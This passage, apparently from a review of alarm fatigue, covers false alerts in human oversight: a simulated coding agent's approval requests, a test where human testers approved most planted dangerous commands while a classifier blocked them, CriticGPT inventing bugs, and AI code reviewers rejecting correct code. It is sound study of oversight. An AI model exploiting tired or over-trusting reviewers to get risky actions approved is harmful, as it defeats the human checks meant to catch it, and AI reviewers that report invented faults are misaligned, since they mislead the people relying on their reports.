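the sum, over all cases, of (cost of an error × chance that whoever handles the case gets it wrong)

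while giving nobody more cases than they have time for. The team can change the limits from day to day as people come and go. In tests with nine simulated analysts reviewing alerts about financial fraud, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other methods.

In this model, a false alarm takes a place on an analyst's list, so another case goes to a less suitable analyst or to the software. The model leaves out fatigue, so an analyst is as accurate on the hundredth case as on the first.

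Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, put it in. Their method is called FALCON. Each case sent to the reviewer adds one to a workload count, and cases that the software handles add nothing. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. After n cases, in the declining part, it is

floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + exp[k(n − m)])

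where m is the point at which accuracy is falling fastest and k sets how sudden the fall is. In one of their example curves, a reviewer starts at 80 percent accuracy, soon reaches about 95 percent, is at 72.5 percent halfway through the session and ends near 50 percent. The reviewer recovers only between sessions.

FALCON learns when to call on the reviewer and keeps the total number of checks near a target with the same kind of multiplier as in the previous section. Here, a needless check uses up one of the available checks and also makes all the later ones less reliable. The penalty for a check is therefore higher early in a session than the remaining time alone would suggest, except during the warm-up, when a few easy cases may even help.

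On four sets of images, FALCON, a method designed for reviewers who tire, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the best older method, averaged over different amounts of human involvement. On one of these sets, Zhang and colleagues also trained every method on particular patterns of fatigue. FALCON led by 5.0 points when reviewers tired rapidly and by only 0.8 when they stayed sharp. All these reviewers were simulated. Zhang and colleagues did take one fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, who caught 78 percent of cancers at first and 66 percent after 100 readings, but they applied it to simulated readers of colon-tissue slides. FALCON treats every case as equally tiring, though a false alarm that takes a day to disprove is presumably more tiring than one that takes a minute.

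### Turan's simulation of approval requests

Turan applied these ideas to an AI coding agent that asks permission before acting. He wrote 125 possible actions and labeled 42 safe, 52 risky enough to need approval and 31 bad enough to block. He counted the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. He deliberately made many of the 125 hard to judge. Some disguised a destructive command, while others looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages that the agent could easily fetch again.

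Simple rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Any action that scored at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the others went ahead. The reviewer's reliability on review number ℓ was

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60 percent at the 45th and 20 percent at the 65th, where it stays. Turan tried different thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the system never escalated them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

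| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For the middle row, escalating everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with about 35 at the safest rate, so the extra oversight makes the system less safe. The safest rate still means 80 reviews for someone who starts to tire after 25, because the scoring system is so poor on these actions that a tired reviewer is better than none.

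The result depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer could take the highest scores first, escalating more actions would never do harm in this model. The extra actions would come last, too late to tire the reviewer for the others, and the reviewer would still catch a fifth of the dangerous ones. Turan's reviewer cannot choose the order, which is realistic for an agent that stops and waits for permission but less so for a team with a backlog of alerts.

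Only a third of the simulation's 125 actions are safe, so when the system escalates everything, much of the reviewer's fatigue comes from real dangers. In ordinary use, where most actions are harmless, false alarms would cause nearly all of it. The simulation therefore shows how too many escalations of any kind could affect a reviewer, but its percentages don't apply to a system where dangers are rare.

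Most importantly, Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the real one might fall more gently or start well below 100 percent. He proposes a study with people to measure it. He also labeled the actions by himself. When he had a language model play three reviewers, one called 87 actions safe and another only 45, and their majority verdict matched his label 74 percent of the time.

### Why people may stop checking a reliable system

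Reviewers can be rested and have plenty of time and still not check an AI system's output. In a 2025 paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more an employer has to pay people to check it properly. According to Knowledge at Wharton, firms may respond by delaying adoption of the better system, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable one because it keeps people engaged. An earlier Stanford HAI article about work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, raises the same concern with the example of drivers who get lazy about checking their mirrors.

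Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. In their model, the AI gives a wrong answer with probability p. A worker who makes an effort e catches the error with probability q(e), and the effort costs the worker c(e). The final answer is then correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

Suppose the employer pays R for each correct answer. Extra effort increases the worker's pay only when the AI is wrong, so the worker tries harder up to the point where

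R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the expected gain from a little more effort, and the right side is the added burden of that effort. If p halves, R has to double to keep the effort the same.

Yin and colleagues illustrate their model with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, which makes the worker's effort equal to R × p. The employer must then pay 8 per correct answer for the worker to catch 80 percent of the AI's errors if the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, 80 if it is wrong 1 percent of the time and 800 if it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. In each case, the effort costs the worker only 0.32. They prove that any payment based only on accuracy must rise without limit as errors become rarer, though a more complicated one might rise more slowly.

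The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero, so the employer can't fine a worker who misses an error. It also assumes that workers care only about money and effort and know how often the AI is wrong. Many nurses and engineers would check the AI's work for other reasons than pay, though Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when the AI rarely fails. Workers may also misjudge the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that whether a better AI improves the joint result depends partly on how such misjudgments affect people's effort.

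Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. This is some evidence for the basic claim that effort falls, but not for the steep rise in the pay needed to restore it.

### When fewer errors help and when they don't

A better AI makes fewer errors, but workers also check it less, so the number of errors that get through can rise or fall. Suppose the employer in the example keeps paying 8 per correct answer. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the worker catches 80 percent of the errors and 2 percent of final answers are wrong. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time, the worker catches only 40 percent and 3 percent of final answers are wrong. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, the worker catches hardly any errors, but only 0.9 percent of final answers are wrong. Replacing the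 first AI with a better one raises the share of wrong final answers unless the new one is wrong less than 2.5 percent of the time.

In the queueing model and in Turan's simulation, fewer false alarms help as long as the system still catches the same dangers, because fewer healthy scans jump the queue or the reviewer tires later. But the common view that fewer false alarms always help is wrong when false alarms fall only because somebody has set a stricter threshold, since the system then misses more dangers too.

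How a more accurate AI affects reviewers' motivation to check depends on what they do when they don't check. If they ignore alerts by default, as a security analyst with thousands a day may have to, a check changes the outcome only if the alert is real. When about 2 percent of alerts are real, halving the false alarms nearly doubles the chance that a check will be worthwhile, so reviewers have more reason to look. If they instead accept the AI's output by default, as a programmer may do with an agent's approval requests, a check changes the outcome only if the output is wrong. Each improvement in accuracy then gives them less reason to look.

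As an alarm improves from 2 percent real alerts to 98 percent, people can go from being tempted to ignore every alert to being tempted to act on every one. Removing false alarms is clearly good for vigilance when most alerts are false. When nearly all are real, removing more false alarms may encourage over-reliance, although so few remain that the total harm may still be smaller.

Employers can make checking worthwhile in other ways, but these also take attention. Yin and colleagues suggest that the employer replace a small share of the AI's answers with wrong ones and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If 5 percent of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 16, the worker in the example catches 80 percent of errors however reliable the AI is, at an average cost of 0.64 per task. But the worker then spends some attention on errors that the employer invented. *When Thinking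 Pays Off* (2025) found a similar trade-off, in which bonuses that changed with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people completed fewer tasks.

Another option is to stop asking people to check the cases where they are least likely to find anything. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, the best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to let the AI take a task a skill in its own right. Both approaches save attention without much loss of safety only if the AI's worst mistakes are among its uncertain cases, because nobody will check a dangerous action that it is confidently wrong about.

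## Laboratory experiments with false alarms and needless prompts

Turan had to assume how quickly reviewers become less careful, and Axelsson had to assume that his security officer would stop believing the alarms. Researchers can test such assumptions in the laboratory by controlling how often an alarm is wrong and recording how people respond. These experiments address the first two links in the claim, which are that wrong alerts take up attention and that something else suffers as a result.

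### Answering as many alarms as are real

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were real. The alarms had three levels of urgency, shown by green, yellow or red lights and matching sounds from aircraft cockpits. About 90 percent of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were real, so they ignored most alarms when most were false. The rest answered all of them or none.

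Psychologists call the majority's behavior probability matching. It is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell which alarms are real. If 25 of 100 alarms are real and a student answers 25 at random, about 6 of those will be real and 19 false. If 75 are real and the student answers 75 at random, about 19 real alarms go unanswered. When all the alarms look alike, either all are worth answering or none are, so the small group who went to extremes had the better strategy.

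This is good evidence for the cry-wolf effect. It also suggests that the first link partly corrects itself, because people who ignore most alarms lose less time to them, though they miss more dangers. The lowest reliability Bliss and colleagues tested was 25 percent. Many AI advisors are right far less often, and a reviewer whose alerts are right 2 percent of the time may not answer exactly 2 percent of them.

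In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students sorted items in a simulated factory using a warning indicator. They partly adapted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment.

### Acting on alerts and relaxing between them

An alarm gives information both when it sounds and when it is silent, so *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance is taking no precautions when there is no alert. Reliance in this sense can be sensible, unlike over-reliance.

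In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance. If an alarm never misses a fault, its user can safely concentrate on other work until it sounds, however many false alarms it gives. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. Each student did 80 half-minute trials, half of which included a failure.

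The researchers divided the students into four groups of eight. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students with an imperfect alarm knew which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Average time to report a failure | Time when a true alarm sounded | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) |
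|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

The students with false alarms did worse on the gauge than students who had no alarm. They eventually agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms, but they took four times as long as the group with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also accepted 35 percent of the false alarms.

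The joystick results matter more for the second link. Dixon and colleagues measured how far the target strayed in the seconds before any failure or alarm. Students whose alarm sometimes went off falsely but never missed a failure could safely have ignored the gauge during those seconds, yet their average error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect alarm or none. False alarms had apparently led them to watch the gauge even when the alarm was silent, at the expense of tracking the target. The group whose alarm missed failures averaged 182, and with so few students the difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance.

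Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The sounds themselves may have been distracting. People may notice false alarms more readily than misses and conclude that the whole device is unreliable. The students may also have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster. That would have made sense in this experiment, because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and was wrong in 32 of them. People would not have the same reason to prepare for an alarm that sounds once a week. An earlier eye-tracking experiment with simulated drones, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes toward the system readings and away from their other tasks, but it too was small.

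Each alarm in the Dixon experiment made only one kind of error. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested cues that made both. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. Before each grid, a red cue indicated a threat or a green one indicated no threat. For two of the groups, green cues were right 90 percent of the time, but red cues were right 95 percent of the time for the first group and 75 percent for the second. The first group became less inclined to report a threat after a green cue, while the second ignored its equally accurate green cues. Less accurate green cues did not change how students responded to red ones.

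False alarms can therefore take up a reviewer's attention twice, first for the false alarm itself and then for cases that the machine had correctly cleared, which the reviewer may go back over. Wiczorek and colleagues showed students both colors and told them after every trial whether they had been right, so false alarms are unlikely to have been simply easier to see. They suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, and so stop relaxing as soon as they have any doubt about the system. Students in all four groups did worse than they would have by following the cues blindly.

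Evidence from other tasks is mixed, however. In the cockpit experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots steered better when their alarm gave more false alerts. About 72 percent of the alerts those pilots received were correct, compared with 56 percent for the false-alarm group in the Dixon experiment. This may explain why the results differed, but the two tasks also differed in many other ways.

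### Air traffic controllers who act before the alarm

Air traffic controllers receive an automatic conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records from around the time of 495 alerts, 45 percent of which were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that these controllers responded more slowly. A conference paper by the same group, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), compared five facilities and found that those with higher false-alert rates did not have more cases of aircraft actually coming too close.

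The main explanation is that controllers were watching the aircraft themselves. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so the alert was a backup. When it did sound, they had their own evidence about whether it was real. The students in the Bliss experiment had a demanding task and much less information for judging in advance which alarms were real. False conflict alerts may also be easier to forgive than false alarms in a laboratory if the aircraft are heading toward each other.

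Reviewers of AI alerts differ in whether they can check the raw data themselves. A radiologist reads the whole scan whether or not the software marks it, much as an air traffic controller watches the radar, but a security analyst can't read a million log records and has to depend on the alerts. In the air traffic study, controllers depended more on the alert when a conflict was hard to visualize, and they were also less inclined to comply with it.

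The study compared a handful of facilities that may have differed in traffic, training and much else, so it can't rule out a modest cry-wolf effect. About 45 percent of the alerts it covered were false, and its results may not hold where false or nuisance alerts are much more common. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91 percent of low-altitude warnings at centers handling cruising aircraft were a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace were false.

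### One dangerous command among harmless prompts

Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, ran the largest experiment on people who supervise AI agents. Claude Code used to ask users to approve individual actions by default. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this classifier with human approval.

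Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no consequences because only the text changed and the command never ran.

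The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, which means that both blocked 137.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
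| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester working alongside the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people. Meyer and Kuchar left out this kind of shared error when they calculated how much a person and a machine could gain by working together.

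Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like alert fatigue, and is the closest thing to a measurement of the decline that Turan assumed. But Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything at first, while these testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even at the start. If all testers had kept up the early rate, they would have blocked about 180 commands instead of 143, so fatigue within the session accounts for only a small part of the failure. Some testers may already have had the habit of approving prompts, since everyday users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts.

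It is also uncertain whether earlier prompts caused the decline. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the dangerous prompt after 50 others may have differed from those who saw it early. Someone who clicks through quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner and may also be more careless to begin with. Random placement would remove most of this problem, and a second group with far fewer harmless prompts would help separate the effect of the prompts from ordinary tiredness.

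The low blocking rate may not hold in real projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. People whose own files are at risk might check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a person who catches one is more alert afterwards.

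Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a change it wanted to make. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for small biases in the design to explain, but signal detection theory requires a false alarm rate as well as a hit rate, and Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Wrong blocks also take up the user's attention, because the agent sometimes responds by asking for permission, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

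### AI critics that invent bugs

Checking written criticism of code can take much longer than answering a permission prompt, which takes seconds. In an early study of such criticism, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code, then trained CriticGPT on the contractors' ratings of different reviews.

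CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, although the humans had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than they did. Reviews with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The threshold in a simpler alarm controls the same trade-off.

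Some contractors started from a review that CriticGPT had already written. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by people working alone. So the contractors could recognize some of the invented bugs, but they let others through. The study did not measure how long they spent on them.

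Another OpenAI test offers a rare comparison between checking the critic's complaints and reviewing answers without them. The critic examined ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and 24 percent of the time they found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, the figure was 6 percent. About three quarters of the critic's complaints led to no such change, but checking them was still four times as likely to lower a rating substantially as reviewing answers without its help. Part of the difference could come from critiques persuading people to mark down answers that were fine.

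OpenAI later gave more weight to the reader's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that deliberately misses some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool. It should report a finding only when this sum is positive:

(chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

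A finding is therefore worth reporting when the chance that it is right exceeds

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

If a real bug would waste 120 minutes, checking a finding takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing 10 minutes, findings are worth reporting when they have at least a 19 percent chance of being right. If checking takes an hour, the threshold rises to 54 percent. The formula values each minute of checking the same, although time is worth more on busy days.

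Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7 percent of the new reviewer's comments. This figure only approximates the share of comments that are correct, since a developer can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one.

AI reviewers still reject some correct code, and they do so more often when asked to explain their verdicts and propose fixes. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers rejected 10.6 percent of programs labeled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0 percent when asked for all three. They accepted about as many faulty programs either way. But many of the programs labeled correct had real defects, and on programs that were in fact correct the rates were 3.7 and 5.9 percent. Counting false alarms therefore requires an answer key more accurate than the advisor being tested.

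Developers can also use a second model to remove invented comments before anyone reads them. *HalluJudge* (2026) tested this on software projects at Atlassian. The best version had a precision and recall of 0.85, so it caught 85 percent of the comments that didn't fit the code, and 15 percent of the comments it flagged were sound. Such a filter saves reading time, but removing sound comments can make reviewers miss real problems.

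### Radiologists shown wrong findings

Experiments with radiologists mostly measure over-reliance. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI for the first reading. For the other three, they saw results they believed came from real AI programs, but the researchers had written the results and made 12 of them wrong. The analysis covers five radiologists because a sixth realized the AI results weren't real.

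For the four cancers that the supposed AI labeled normal, the radiologists failed to order a follow-up 2.7 percent of the time without AI and 21 to 33 percent of the time with it. For the eight healthy patients it labeled abnormal, they ordered unnecessary follow-ups 51 percent of the time without AI and 81 to 86 percent with it. These eight cases must have been difficult even without AI. Unnecessary follow-ups were slightly more common when the radiologists believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file, perhaps because agreeing with a recorded result seemed legally safer.

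A false alarm that a reviewer accepts can take up more attention than one they dismiss, because someone must perform and read each needless follow-up scan. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied commercial software that looks for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans, half of which included at least one false finding by the software. For the falsely marked arteries, the three least experienced readers recommended 9 follow-up MRI scans without the software and 21 with it. The three most experienced recommended slightly fewer with it.

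Experience offered less protection in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. Twenty-seven radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions from a simulated AI and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

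Kim's study also contains evidence against the first link. With the software, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds per scan, and every experience group got faster, even though half the scans included a false finding. The least experienced readers found all of the aneurysms, up from 69 percent without the software. The time averages combine scans with correct and false findings, so false findings may still have slowed readers down on the scans where they appeared. But an advisor with many false alarms can save attention overall if it shows people where to look.

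Working radiologists describe almost the opposite experience. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only 11 percent said the software shortened their reading, and 34 percent said the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. Two of the 65 said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their own first impression.

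People may be poor judges of their own trust, so the survey doesn't refute the experiments. The reliability of the alerts could also explain much of the difference. Half of Bernstein's X-rays showed cancer, and the study was designed so that 41 of the 49 abnormal results (84 percent) were right. In the survey, fewer than one radiologist in five thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. If radiologists adjust to an alarm's reliability as Bliss's students did, they will tend to believe results like Bernstein's and doubt alerts from the systems in the survey. Experiments in which disease is common may therefore exaggerate over-reliance and understate the time people lose to alerts they don't believe.

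### Why these experiments say little about harm

The evidence that wrong alerts draw attention is fairly strong, since people in several experiments kept checking or answering alarms that were often wrong. Whether they draw it away from real risks is harder to test in a laboratory, because the researcher decides what else needs attention. Dixon told his students to give the joystick and the gauge equal priority, so any glance at one took time from the other. A security analyst who checks a false alarm might otherwise have taken a break, done paperwork or investigated a real attack. The radiologists in the reader studies had no second task, and no other patient was waiting while they considered a false aneurysm.

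Nobody could be harmed in these experiments either. The target was only an image drifting across a screen, and Anthropic's dangerous commands never ran. Bernstein's X-rays were several years old, so a wrong decision could not change anyone's treatment. Researchers can count missed dangers in such settings, but a miss in real work may be anything from harmless to disastrous, depending on whether a backup or a colleague catches it.

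Realistic danger rates would also require much larger experiments. If one permission prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and each tester saw 100, only about one session in ten would include a dangerous command. Anthropic would have needed more than 10,000 testers to observe as many decisions about dangerous commands as it did with 1,053.

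## Trials and outcome studies in hospitals

Hospital studies can test all three links in the claim because they follow real patients. Most count alerts, but fewer record how staff respond, and only a handful compare patients treated with and without the alerts.

### Bedside alarms and repeated reminders

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five San Francisco intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients, 381,560 of them audible. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

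Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six serious disturbances of heart rhythm and judged 88.8 percent of them false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97 percent for one kind of slow heartbeat. One patient set off 5,725 of the alarms because most of the wires on the patient's chest picked up only a weak signal. Another wire picked up a strong signal, so software that used every wire might have avoided many of these alarms. The 88.8 percent figure depends heavily on this patient, and the alarms examined were only about 3 percent of those that sounded.

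Correct alarms often needed no response either. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, and 502 were correct. One patient had 334 of the real episodes, and an implanted device quickly ended each of them. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died. A nurse who ignored every ventricular tachycardia alarm would almost always have been right, but would have missed those 12 episodes.

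Drew and colleagues did not record what the nurses did, so their counts can't show how many real alarms went unanswered. They also describe a death that drew press attention in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. The case shows that false alarms can contribute to a death, but it can't show how often this happens. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers still lack evidence on how closely alarm fatigue follows the number of alarms. Studies of newer devices report similar complaints. In the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts found mainly negative effects, and staff in some of them ignored alarms or turned them off.

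Responses to written reminders are better recorded because the software logs each click. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and screening tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

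Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent drop in the acceptance rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10 percent drop. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no pattern of decline over the following months, so the study found no sign that clinicians get used to a message. The researchers conclude that fatigue comes from having too much to sort through at once.

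Some of the drop in acceptance may be arithmetic. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If one more reminder of the same kind were always worthless and the clinician always dismissed it, the acceptance rate would fall by 24 percent even if the clinician treated the other reminders exactly as before. That is within the study's margin of error, which runs from 18 to 40 percent. Similarly, if clinicians never accepted repeated reminders, a rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats would lower acceptance by about 7 percent, which is within the margin of error that runs from 5 to 14 percent. The study is good evidence that many reminders are useless to the people who receive them, but weaker evidence that useless reminders make people neglect useful ones, which is what the claim requires.

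### Sepsis predictions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019.

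Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. The score reached the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, but the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. The 843 cases it caught made up 12 percent of the flagged stays (its positive predictive value), so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the model would have scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63 percent of the time.

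Even a correct alert is useful only if staff don't already know about the problem. Of the 843 patients whose sepsis the model caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have improved. The researchers wrote that the alerts created "a large burden of alert fatigue", but they counted alerts and did not observe how anyone responded.

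Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses better, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67 percent of cases it already missed. The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes that were too imprecise.

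These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 health care organizations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For a fair comparison, it set each version's threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

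| Health system (version 2) | Visits with sepsis | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 21 |

The new version was better at every site. The original's positive predictive value at the same hit rate was 7 to 14 percent. Depending on the site, the new version's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests. But at every site, at least 74 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The base rate of sepsis explains some of the differences between sites. MetroHealth's false-positive rate was one third of Oregon's, but a smaller share of its alerts were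 correct because sepsis was much rarer there.

The figures in the last column of the table are higher than the positive predictive values would suggest because they count every score above the threshold, and the same patient can exceed it many times. Hospitals can silence repeats for several hours after each alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones much more accurate. At the start of a visit, the model can't produce reliable scores until it has a blood count. The researchers had to exclude 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases for this reason, so the real share of missed cases is higher than 40 percent.

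### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

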